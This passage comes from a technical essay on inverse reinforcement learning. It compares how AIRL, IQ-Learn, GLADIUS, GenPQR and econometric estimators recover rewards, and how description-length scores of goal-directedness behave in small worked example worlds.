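In the third row, if start states have the same distribution as successor states, the penalty selects a reward of about 2.2 for being in state 7 and 2.5 for arriving there, minus 4.0 at every step. One large reward would usually have a shorter code than several small ones.

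The length also depends on the dynamics. If button 3 led to state 7 from every state, describing the soft advantage would require naming one button instead of 16, and would take 20 bits instead of 80. The agent's goal would be the same and would still take 12 bits. An analyst who compared the two advantages would conclude that one agent has a much simpler goal than the other, even though only the dynamics differ.

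AIRL does better if g depends only on the state. The 16-state world meets the other conditions of AIRL's theorem, so at an exact equilibrium g is 5 higher in state 7 than in any other state, which is the 12-bit goal plus a constant. This description is short because the analyst restricted g to states, a restriction that happens to be correct in this world. Real training would return 15 slightly different numbers for the other states, and the analyst would have to decide whether to treat them as equal.

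*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) starts from the same observation that equivalent rewards can differ in simplicity. Its method searches for the reward that is equivalent to a learned one and minimizes a cost function, then plots the result for people to inspect. The user chooses the cost function and the definition of equivalence, so the result is simplest only by that user's standard. According to the paper, rewards that differ by potential shaping or by a positive factor can safely be treated as equivalent in most applications. Ignoring the factor is not safe for a description-length score, because the factor changes how often a soft-optimal agent makes mistakes. If the reward in state 7 were doubled from 5 to 10, recording the same 100 actions would take 186 bits instead of 115.

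### How many bits are in a reward network?

In large problems the returned reward is a neural network. Multiplying its number of weights by the bits per weight gives a length that can far exceed what the goal needs, and that is the same for every goal the network could represent. For example, MacDermott and colleagues represented utility functions over states by a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. With one input for each of 16 states, such a network has 4,609 weights and biases. At 8 bits each, it takes 36,872 bits to state a goal that fits in 12 bits. The agent would have to act for about 13,000 steps before this goal account became shorter than the uniform code.

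A score computed in this way mainly compares architectures. A policy network with the same inputs and hidden layer has 16 outputs, while the reward network has one, and the policy network takes 67,712 bits. If both networks predict equally well, every agent in this world scores about 31,000 bits in favour of having a goal, but if the reward network also takes the button as an input, it grows to 69,640 bits and every agent scores below zero.

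*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) calls codes that use a fixed precision for every parameter "highly inefficient" for deep learning models. It describes a better option, a variational code, which treats the weights as random variables. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution over weights, and the code length of the parameters is the KL divergence of the fitted distribution from that prior. A weight that the data barely constrain adds almost nothing to the code length.

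A prequential code sends data without sending the model's weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and train it on the data sent so far, and each new item takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the current model gives it. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found that deep networks compress data well under this code, despite their many parameters. With the variational code they also compressed the data, but predicted less well. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how complex a learned function is.

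The prequential total covers the data and the model together. To estimate the length of the model alone, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the area between the learning curve and its final level, which is the extra description length from predicting before the model had learned. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this estimate by proving that the prequential regret is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. That length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm produces on the given inputs, so a different algorithm could give a different length for the same function.

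These papers code observed labels, but inverse reinforcement learning observes only actions, so it has no reward labels to code. Coding the actions with a learned policy measures the policy rather than the reward. Suppose a learner in the 16-state world predicts each press from counts of earlier presses in the same state, with every count starting at one. It needs about 186 bits on average to code 100 steps, while the true policy would need 115. The 71-bit difference measures what the learner had to find out. It is almost the same as the 72 bits needed to encode the policy table's hypothesis, and far more than the 12 bits needed to encode the goal.

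A variational code for IQ-Learn's Q-function would have the same problem if the data term is the policy likelihood. Adding a constant to all Q-values in a state does not change that likelihood, so the code uses few bits to describe such shifts. It uses bits mainly to describe the differences between actions, which determine the policy.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) deals with the redundancy of network weights more directly. It proves that there is a two-part code whose overhead on long records involves the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity that can be far below the number of weights. For AIRL, it would be natural to compute the coefficient of the trained discriminator, which would measure how complicated a classifier of transitions has to be, including both g and the potential h.

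The analyst could instead treat the trained reward network's outputs as labels and code those, but this measures only the reward function that training happened to return from the shaping class.

### A reward that restates the policy

AIRL's score f ends up as the soft advantage. IQ-Learn without a penalty returns the same function, up to a constant, if its Q-values start at zero. In the 16-state world, the goal account for this reward takes 195 bits: 64 for the favourite button in each state, 16 for two log-probabilities and 115 for the actions. The policy table takes 8 bits fewer because one of its two probabilities determines the other. Dropping a constant from the reward saves the same 8 bits, which makes the two accounts equal in length. An analyst would conclude that the agent has only habits, although a 127-bit description of the same behaviour exists.

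For a soft-optimal agent, the soft advantage has the same role as the reward for habits that Mindermann and Armstrong pair with a greedy planner. When the soft advantage is used as the reward, the soft value is zero in every state, so a planner that looks ahead makes the same choices as a greedy one. A score that fixes a far-sighted planner in advance therefore still admits the circular reward. The greedy pair fits the behaviour perfectly, but Mindermann and Armstrong add that the agent's regret under it is zero everywhere, so it can't be used to identify any choice as a mistake.

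Mindermann and Armstrong considered two complexity measures that include running time and found that the degenerate pairs remain among the simplest, even though the circular reward has to run the policy once for every action it evaluates. For the greedy pair, their proof needs a planner that can read the reward's program, identify the policy inside it and run that policy directly.

That trick isn't available with a fixed soft-optimal planner, but a penalty on planning time would still favour the circular reward. Under the circular reward, soft value iteration started from V = 0 finishes after one sweep, because V = 0 is already the solution. Under the true reward, information about the goal spreads one step per sweep, so the planner needs at least 50 sweeps to head for a goal 50 steps away.

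The circular reward is much shorter if the code may refer to the next state. "A bonus for arriving in state 7" then replaces the list of 16 buttons, and the total falls to 135 bits. But training returns numbers for states and buttons, so the analyst would have to find the goal by hand afterwards, by noticing that all the favoured buttons lead to the same state. Giving the direct coder the same access to the wiring would again remove the advantage of the goal account.

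### If a score only has to predict

By Dennett's test, something is an agent if attributing a goal to it helps us predict what it does. All three methods can predict the expert well, but whether this is enough depends on whether the score penalizes complexity.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) has no such penalty. On average, nothing predicts an agent's actions better than the agent's own policy, so the number of bits the policy saves over a uniform code is an upper bound on MEG. For 100 steps in the 16-state world, the bound is 285 bits, and the agent that heads for state 7 has an MEG equal to that bound. The agent from the previous section that visits the states in a fixed cycle has the same bound, but its MEG is zero if utility may depend only on the state. The policy likelihood is the same for both agents, so it can't replace the search over utility functions.

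If the class of utility functions is rich enough and lets utility depend on actions as well, it contains the soft advantage. The bound then becomes exact, and a method without an inner planning loop can compute MEG correctly. But in this case MEG measures only how far the policy is from random and gives no information about its goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that with such a class every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. For example, they note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

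If the score penalizes complexity, the returned reward can be of some use, provided that the analyst has a valid code for it and runs the planner once to get its reward likelihood. The goal account is the minimum length over all rewards, so the length computed from any one reward cannot be below it. The same holds for the weighted average that Orseau and colleagues use, because each further goal can only raise the probability of the record. For a fixed direct account, the returned reward therefore gives a lower bound on the full score. In the 16-state world, the soft advantage gives −8 bits, while the full score is 60 bits. A clearly positive score would be evidence of a goal, but a negative one may only mean that training returned a member of the shaping class with a long code.

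The objection also assumes that the predictions concern the environment in which the agent was trained or observed. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limit of their measure. A utility function may predict well in one setting only because it correlates there with the agent's real goal, and they suggest that intervening on the environment could help distinguish the two.

In the 16-state world, the reward of 5 in state 7 and the soft advantage for the old wiring assign every action the same probability before the buttons are shuffled again. If another 100 steps are recorded after the shuffle, the reward of 5 in state 7 still encodes them in 115 bits. The soft advantage still predicts the old buttons, so if the most likely button has changed in every state, it needs about 665 bits, compared with 400 for the uniform code.

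## How can a likelihood or an identified reward be restored, and at what cost?

GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn provide neither a short code for a reward nor a reward likelihood. An analyst can add them after training, or switch to an estimator that keeps the Bellman equation without solving it again for every candidate reward. The methods for adding them after training combine known bounds with the definition of the score. Unless a source is named, these methods are inferences, not published procedures.

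### Propose a goal, then score it

An analyst can use a loop-free method to generate a few candidate rewards and run the planner only on those, rather than on every reward a nested search would try. Good candidates are AIRL's state-only g, the reward implied by IQ-Learn's Q, and simplified versions of either, such as a bonus for the one state where g is highest. Any reward that the analyst scores exactly gives an upper bound on the goal account, so the bound stays valid even if a bad candidate makes it loose.

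The learned policy also gives a lower bound on the length of the goal account. If it matches the expert's policy, no goal can encode the actions in fewer bits on average. In the 16-state world, the goal account therefore takes at least 115 bits, and proposing state 7 as the goal shows that it takes at most 127. The policy table takes 187 bits, so the score lies between 60 and 72 bits. For the agent with an unrelated favourite button in each state, using the soft advantage gives a score between −8 and 72 bits, and the correct value is zero.

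In a large environment, scoring a reward means training a new agent on it. GAIL took 25 million steps to imitate an expert on HalfCheetah. If training on a fixed reward takes about as long, scoring ten candidate rewards would take 250 million steps.

Training also stops before it reaches the exact soft-optimal policy. The code remains valid because the sender and receiver only have to compute the same probabilities, which they do if they run the same procedure with the same random seed. But the bound then applies to agents that plan by that procedure. This hardly matters in the 16-state world, where soft value iteration from V = 0 gives the exact action probabilities after two sweeps, even though the value of an ordinary state is then only 7.1 and has yet to rise to 46.5.

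### Adding up many goals

Orseau and colleagues average over goals instead of choosing the best one, and a single proposal gives only one term of that average. In the 16-state world, rewards of 4.9 and 5.1 in state 7 predict the record almost as well as 5. Over 100 steps, all the reward sizes together contribute about eight times as much probability as the best one alone, which shortens the code from 127 bits to 124. The exact sum requires planning for all 4,096 combinations of state and size. An analyst could estimate the 3-bit difference from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak, but this misses any unproposed goal that fits equally well.

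Bayesian samplers draw rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two rewards' posterior probabilities, so the marginal likelihood, which is the total of prior times likelihood over all rewards, cancels. Comparing agents with devices requires the marginal likelihood, and getting it from the samples takes a further calculation.

A sampler also normally solves a planning problem for each reward it visits. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) describes two older attempts by economists to reduce this computation. Imai and others (2009) sampled rewards and solved the Bellman equation together, which reduced the computation to about that of a model without dynamics, though the method still needs transition probabilities. Norets (2012) used neural networks to approximate part of the computation.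 Faster sampling helps an analyst find the likely rewards, but computing the marginal likelihood remains a separate problem.

### Searching over potentials

If the expert's policy and the transition probabilities are known, the analyst can search for a simple reward without planning at all. As the second section showed, every function v of the state gives a reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

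with exactly the same soft-optimal policy, so the likelihood stays fixed and only the length of the reward changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this freedom to move from one normalisation to another without solving the original problem again. Searching for the shortest reward would be a new use of the same step.

In the 16-state world, let v be x higher in state 7 than in every other state, with the constant set so that moves between two states other than 7 earn 0. The table shows the other rewards for three values of x. The last column is the sum of the absolute values of all 256 state-button rewards.

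| x | Going to state 7 from elsewhere | Staying in state 7 | Leaving state 7 | Sum of absolute rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 2.5 | 76 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 80 |

The row x = 5 is the true reward. A common stand-in for simplicity is a small sum of absolute values, which standard optimisers can minimise and which favours rewards with many zeros. Here the minimum is at x = 0, the entangled reward that lists a favourite button for each state. The analyst therefore has to search using the code length itself, or first restrict the reward to a form they consider simple.

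One such restriction is easy to impose. A state-only reward requires

γ(E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b]) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. IQ-Learn faces a nonlinear version of this condition because it is still learning the policy. Once the policy is fixed, the equations are linear in v. In the 16-state world they read 0.9x = 4.5, and the solution is x = 5.

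When log π is estimated from real data, its errors pass into the reward at full size, and they are largest for rare actions. The agent presses each unfavoured button with probability 0.0095, so estimating the logarithm of that probability to within about 0.1 takes about 10,400 visits to the state. The agent spends less than 1 per cent of its time in any given state other than state 7, so collecting that many visits to one of those states takes about 1.1 million steps. A classifier that shares information between states needs less data, but only if its assumptions about the similarity of the states are right.

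Over 100 steps, about six of the 16 states don't appear. The classifier still outputs probabilities for them, and a search that tries to fit those probabilities will produce a complicated reward to explain behaviour that nobody observed. The analyst should therefore impose the equations only where there are data. Even there, no v satisfies them exactly because of noise. A simple reward that nearly fits has a slightly different policy, so finding its likelihood requires planning again.

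### How much can simplifying a reward change the likelihood?

A tight bound on this change would make the planner run unnecessary. The previous section gave a bound of 2ε/(1−γ) for an error of up to ε in each reward. It holds because the log-probability is Q minus V, and each of these can change by at most ε/(1−γ). In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) use the same difference between Q and V to show that log-probabilities differ by at most twice the largest difference in Q.

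For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per decision. A uniform code for 16 buttons takes only 4 bits, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The bound can't be tightened in general. Suppose the agent chooses between two places that it can never leave, and the simplification adds 0.01 to each reward in one and subtracts 0.01 from each reward in the other. The log-probability of the less likely choice can then change by almost 2 nats.

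The effect is much smaller where the agent can undo its choices. In the 16-state world with γ = 0.99, changing each state's reward by up to 0.01 changes log-probabilities by at most 0.02, because the agent has the same 16 destinations from every state. A bound that accounted for the agent's ability to undo its choices would be more useful, but computing it requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

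The average extra code length is also lower than the worst case. If the expert is soft-optimal for the original reward, the average is a KL divergence of at most half the square of ε/(1−γ), in nats. For γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.72 bits per decision when ε = 0.01, but only 0.0072 bits when ε = 0.001, which is less than one bit over 100 decisions. The finer precision adds about 3.3 bits for each number in the reward, which is acceptable for a goal with a few numbers but too much for a network with thousands of weights.

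### Sampling the normalising constant

Guided cost learning estimates the constant Z in the trajectory likelihood from weighted samples. An analyst could estimate Z the same way for a reward that has already been learned, by sampling from the learned policy.

The difficulty is that the variance of such trajectory weights can grow exponentially with the horizon, as Kang notes. Suppose the agent makes 100 decisions instead of two in the two-state world, with no discounting and a reward of 1 in B. A sampler that chooses uniformly at each step then needs about 2 × 10^10 trajectories to estimate Z to within 10 per cent. The soft-optimal policy goes to B with probability 0.731 until the last decision, where it is indifferent. A sampler that uses 0.70 instead of 0.731 needs only 57 trajectories. The method thus works when the learned policy is almost soft-optimal for the reward in question, which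 is plausible for AIRL's f near equilibrium but not for a simplified or newly proposed reward.

The errors also tend to make the agent look more goal-directed, because they make the record appear shorter than it is. An unbiased estimate of Z gives, on average, too low a value for log Z, since the logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate. With uniform sampling, a single trajectory underestimates log Z by 11.9 nats on average, which takes 17 bits off the record's apparent length. With this estimate, a scored proposal is no longer guaranteed to bound the goal account from above.

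Random transitions add an error that more samples cannot remove, because Z comes from Ziebart's 2008 model, which treats chance outcomes as if the agent could influence them. Suppose the agent starts in A and makes two decisions without discounting, with a reward of 5 in B and moves that fail half the time. A soft-optimal agent chooses "move" first with probability 0.924, while the trajectory model gives 0.987. The model also treats the first move as almost certain to succeed. Its log Z is 1.75 nats higher than the soft value, so even a perfect estimate of Z gives the wrong likelihood for a soft-optimal planner.

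### Hotz and Miller's choice probabilities

Economists found ways to keep the Bellman equation without Rust's nesting long before these adversarial methods existed. Hotz and Miller (1993) use the same link between choice probabilities and values as the anchor-action proof in the second section. Kang describes the resulting estimator:

1. Estimate the probability of each action in each state, and fit a transition model.
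2. Simulate an agent that always takes the anchor action. Its discounted total of the anchor's reward minus the action's log-probability gives V.
3. Compute the reward from V, the log-probabilities and the transition model.

In the two-state world, suppose staying is the anchor action, with known rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B. The state values can then be computed without searching for an optimal policy. An agent that stays in A collects −log 0.378 = 0.974 at every step, which adds up to 1.948 when discounted at γ = 0.5. This is the correct value of A. The same sum in B is (1 + 0.474)/0.5 = 2.948.

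Simulation replaces the large grid, but it depends on the transition model over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. Kang points out that flexible estimates of transition probabilities converge very slowly when the state has many dimensions, so the method needs less computation but more data. Some problems need much less simulation. For example, replacing an engine resets its mileage, so the future after a replacement doesn't depend on the earlier mileage.

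A related idea reduces the computation needed to compare many rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes SCIRL, a classifier that scores each action by the expert's own Q-function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Q-function applies the same weights to the features' discounted totals under the expert's policy. The analyst estimates these totals once and can then evaluate each new reward with only a weighted sum. SCIRL's successor, CSI, handles unknown dynamics with an additional regression.

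Such a score helps to screen goals, but it isn't a reward likelihood, because it assumes that the agent will keep behaving like the expert whichever goal is being scored. An agent with a different reward would behave differently. The receiver of a two-part code also doesn't know the expert's policy, since the code is supposed to convey it. The analyst therefore still has to run the planner on the goals that pass the screen.

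### Su and Judd's constraints

Su and Judd (2012) solve for the reward parameters and the values together in one optimisation problem, maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions subject to the Bellman equation. The solver may violate the equation during the search, as long as it holds at the end. For Rust's buses, the solver chooses 90 values along with the few cost parameters, with one constraint per mileage interval.

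At an exact solution, the likelihood is a genuine reward likelihood, because the probabilities come from values that solve the Bellman equation for the stated reward. The constraints don't distinguish between rewards in the same shaping class, so the analyst still needs a restricted reward or an anchor.

Kang and colleagues report that the approach is much faster than nesting but still scales badly with the number of state variables. It also needs a transition model. They describe it as a linear program, but its constraints are nonlinear because the soft Bellman equation contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In a lecture note, Kang more accurately calls it a constrained optimisation. In general, solvers for such problems guarantee only a local optimum.

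### Learning the reward and the policy in one loop

Zeng and colleagues keep Ziebart's outer loop but replace the full planning run with a single improvement of the policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Make the new policy proportional to exp Q.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's record and one from the new policy.
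4. Change the reward parameters to raise the discounted reward of the expert's trajectory relative to the other one.

Step 1 evaluates a policy without optimising it. In the two-state world, this shortcut doesn't change the result, because one improvement to a policy that goes to B equally often from both states already gives the soft-optimal policy. With exact averages, the reward estimate therefore goes from 0 to 0.980 to 0.999, as in Ziebart's loop. In general, the policy lags behind the reward, and the method keeps the lag small by changing the reward more slowly than the policy.

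Zeng and colleagues prove that after K rounds, with suitable step sizes, both the average gap between the policy's log-probabilities and those of the soft-optimal policy and the average squared gradient of the likelihood are of order 1/√K. Quartering the policy gap therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. A small gradient implies the best reward only if the likelihood is concave, as it is when the reward is linear in its parameters. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory of single-loop methods to neural-network rewards, but requires very wide networks. Even the global maximum of the likelihood doesn't single out one reward in the shaping class unless the network's inputs or structure exclude the others.

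The method needs an environment to act in, but no transition model. Zeng and colleagues tested it using one expert trajectory per task, first with a reward that could depend on the action and then with a state-only reward. On each of five simulated robots, at least one of these two versions scored higher than every competing method. On Ant, for example, they scored 4,984 and 4,675, while f-IRL scored 4,572 and the expert 5,926.

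They also trained agents with disabled legs on the rewards learned from the healthy Ant. The state-only reward led to a score of 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, −1 for IQ-Learn and 320 for the true reward. They list AIRL at 130.3, exactly the figure that Fu and colleagues published in 2017, so they probably copied it rather than rerunning AIRL with the same optimiser. The comparison with f-IRL is more informative, and suggests that likelihood training finds a somewhat better reward, although its score is still more than 40 per cent below the true reward's.

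Zeng and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's failure to a Q-function that doesn't strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Approximation errors may contribute, but even an exact Q-function would imply a reward that depends on the dynamics under which it was learned.

A later version from 2023 works from a fixed dataset. As Kang describes it, the method fits a transition model, solves a planning problem for each reward and penalises policies that leave the recorded data. Because it has no access to the environment, it again uses both a transition model and an inner loop.

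### A likelihood with a Bellman penalty

GLADIUS, the method of Kang and colleagues, works from a fixed record without a transition model or an inner loop. It trains one network for Q and a second network, ζ, that predicts the average next value E[V(s′)]. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust ζ(s,a) to predict V(s′), computed from the current Q, on the recorded transitions.
2. Adjust Q to raise the likelihood of the recorded actions and to reduce the squared Bellman error at the anchor action, whose reward is known.

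The reward is then Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

GLADIUS's second network, ζ, corrects the sampling error that also distorts IQ-Learn's penalty when transitions are random. When moves in the two-state world fail half the time and moving is the anchor, the correct Q has no Bellman error, but the squared error computed from single transitions averages 0.111. GLADIUS estimates this excess from ζ's prediction errors and subtracts it.

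How firmly an anchor action fixes the level of a state's Q-values depends on which state the action leads to. Suppose staying is the anchor in the two-state world, but with γ = 0.99. If both Q-values in B are too high by 1, the inferred reward for leaving B is also too high by 1, yet the Bellman error for staying in B is only 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the loss when squared. If the anchor always led to the same state, as replacing an engine does, the same mistake in any other state would produce a Bellman error of 1. With little data, the choice of anchor may therefore matter more than the choice of network.

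Kang and colleagues prove that the error in Q shrinks with the square root of the number of observations and with the fourth root of the number of gradient steps. They call the method globally convergent. Kang states the conditions more fully in a lecture note. The networks must be able to represent the correct functions, and their outputs must remain sufficiently independent of one another during training. Very wide networks can meet the second condition if their weights change little.

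GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods in simulations of Rust's bus problem and of a version with a very large state space. Replacing the engine is a natural anchor in Rust's problem, so these tests provide little evidence about how GLADIUS performs for agents without an anchor.

### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates the two tasks completely. To use its method, GenPQR, the analyst specifies a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state s, and assumes that the average reward under μ in that state equals g(s). An anchor action is the special case in which μ always chooses the same action.

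1. Fit a classifier to the recorded choices and take its log-probabilities.
2. Start with Q = 0. For each recorded transition, compute log π(a|s) − g(s) plus γ times the average of the current Q at s′ under μ.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this number from s and a, use it as the new Q, and repeat until Q settles.
4. The reward is Q(s,a) minus the average of Q(s,·) under μ, plus g(s).

The method needs no transition model, because the regression averages over next states. Any imitation method can supply the policy in step 1, including AIRL, whose own reward the analyst then discards. Errors in the log-probabilities can grow by a factor of 1/(1−γ) in the estimated reward, and the problem is worst when the expert almost never takes some actions.

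The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns the missing values only from transitions with the anchor action. Both used the same policy, learned with AIRL, in a simulated environment where the anchor's true reward was zero. With 200 trajectories and a rarely used anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70, and both learned rewards had a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR made better use of the data, but its reward was far from exact even with deterministic transitions and a correct anchor.

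Another experiment obtained g from a second dataset that recorded outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 trajectories, the error fell to 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with an anchor. This is a good option in medicine, where hospitals record how patients fare, but it doesn't help when nobody can measure the agent's reward.

The normalisation doesn't matter for comparing policies in the original environment. The paper proves that all rewards in a shaping class give the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the dynamics and γ stay the same. In the two-state world, starting in B, always choosing B is worth 2 under the true reward and choosing at random is worth 1.5. Under the entangled reward the values are 1 and 0.5, so the difference is 0.5 under both rewards. Kang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that counterfactual analysis is impossible if the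 reward is known only up to shaping, although it is unreliable when the dynamics change.

### When the normalisation contains the goal

The estimators differ in what they require and in what fixes the reward:

| Method | Transition model | Works from a fixed record | What fixes the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz and Miller | yes | yes | anchor action |
| Su and Judd | yes | yes | restricted reward or anchor action |
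| Zeng and colleagues | no | no | restricted reward |
| Kang and colleagues (GLADIUS) | no | yes | anchor action |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (GenPQR) | no | yes | known average reward in each state |

An anchor works poorly for an agent whose goal is to be in a certain state. In the 16-state world, the anchor could be the button that keeps the agent where it is. Its true reward is 5 in state 7 and 0 elsewhere, so an analyst who knows the anchor's reward already knows the goal. If the analyst assumes 0 everywhere instead, the exact solution is a reward of 45 for entering state 7 and −45 for leaving it. This solution reproduces the behaviour perfectly but misstates both the goal and the size of the reward.

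GenPQR also lets the analyst assume that the rewards in each state average to zero over the actions. This assumption rules out every state-only reward except zero. In the two-state world, GenPQR then returns −0.25 for each choice that leads to A and 0.25 for each choice that leads to B, which is the same entangled reward as before.

Methods that restrict the reward avoid this problem because they search over an explicit reward function. The analyst can subtract the number of bits needed to state that function from the log-likelihood in bits, which turns the objective into the two-part code. Code lengths change in jumps, so a gradient method needs a smoother substitute, such as the sum of the reward's absolute values. This criterion gave the wrong reward earlier, when the reward could depend on the button. But among state-only rewards that fit the behaviour in the 16-state world, it gives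 5 in state 7 and 0 everywhere else.
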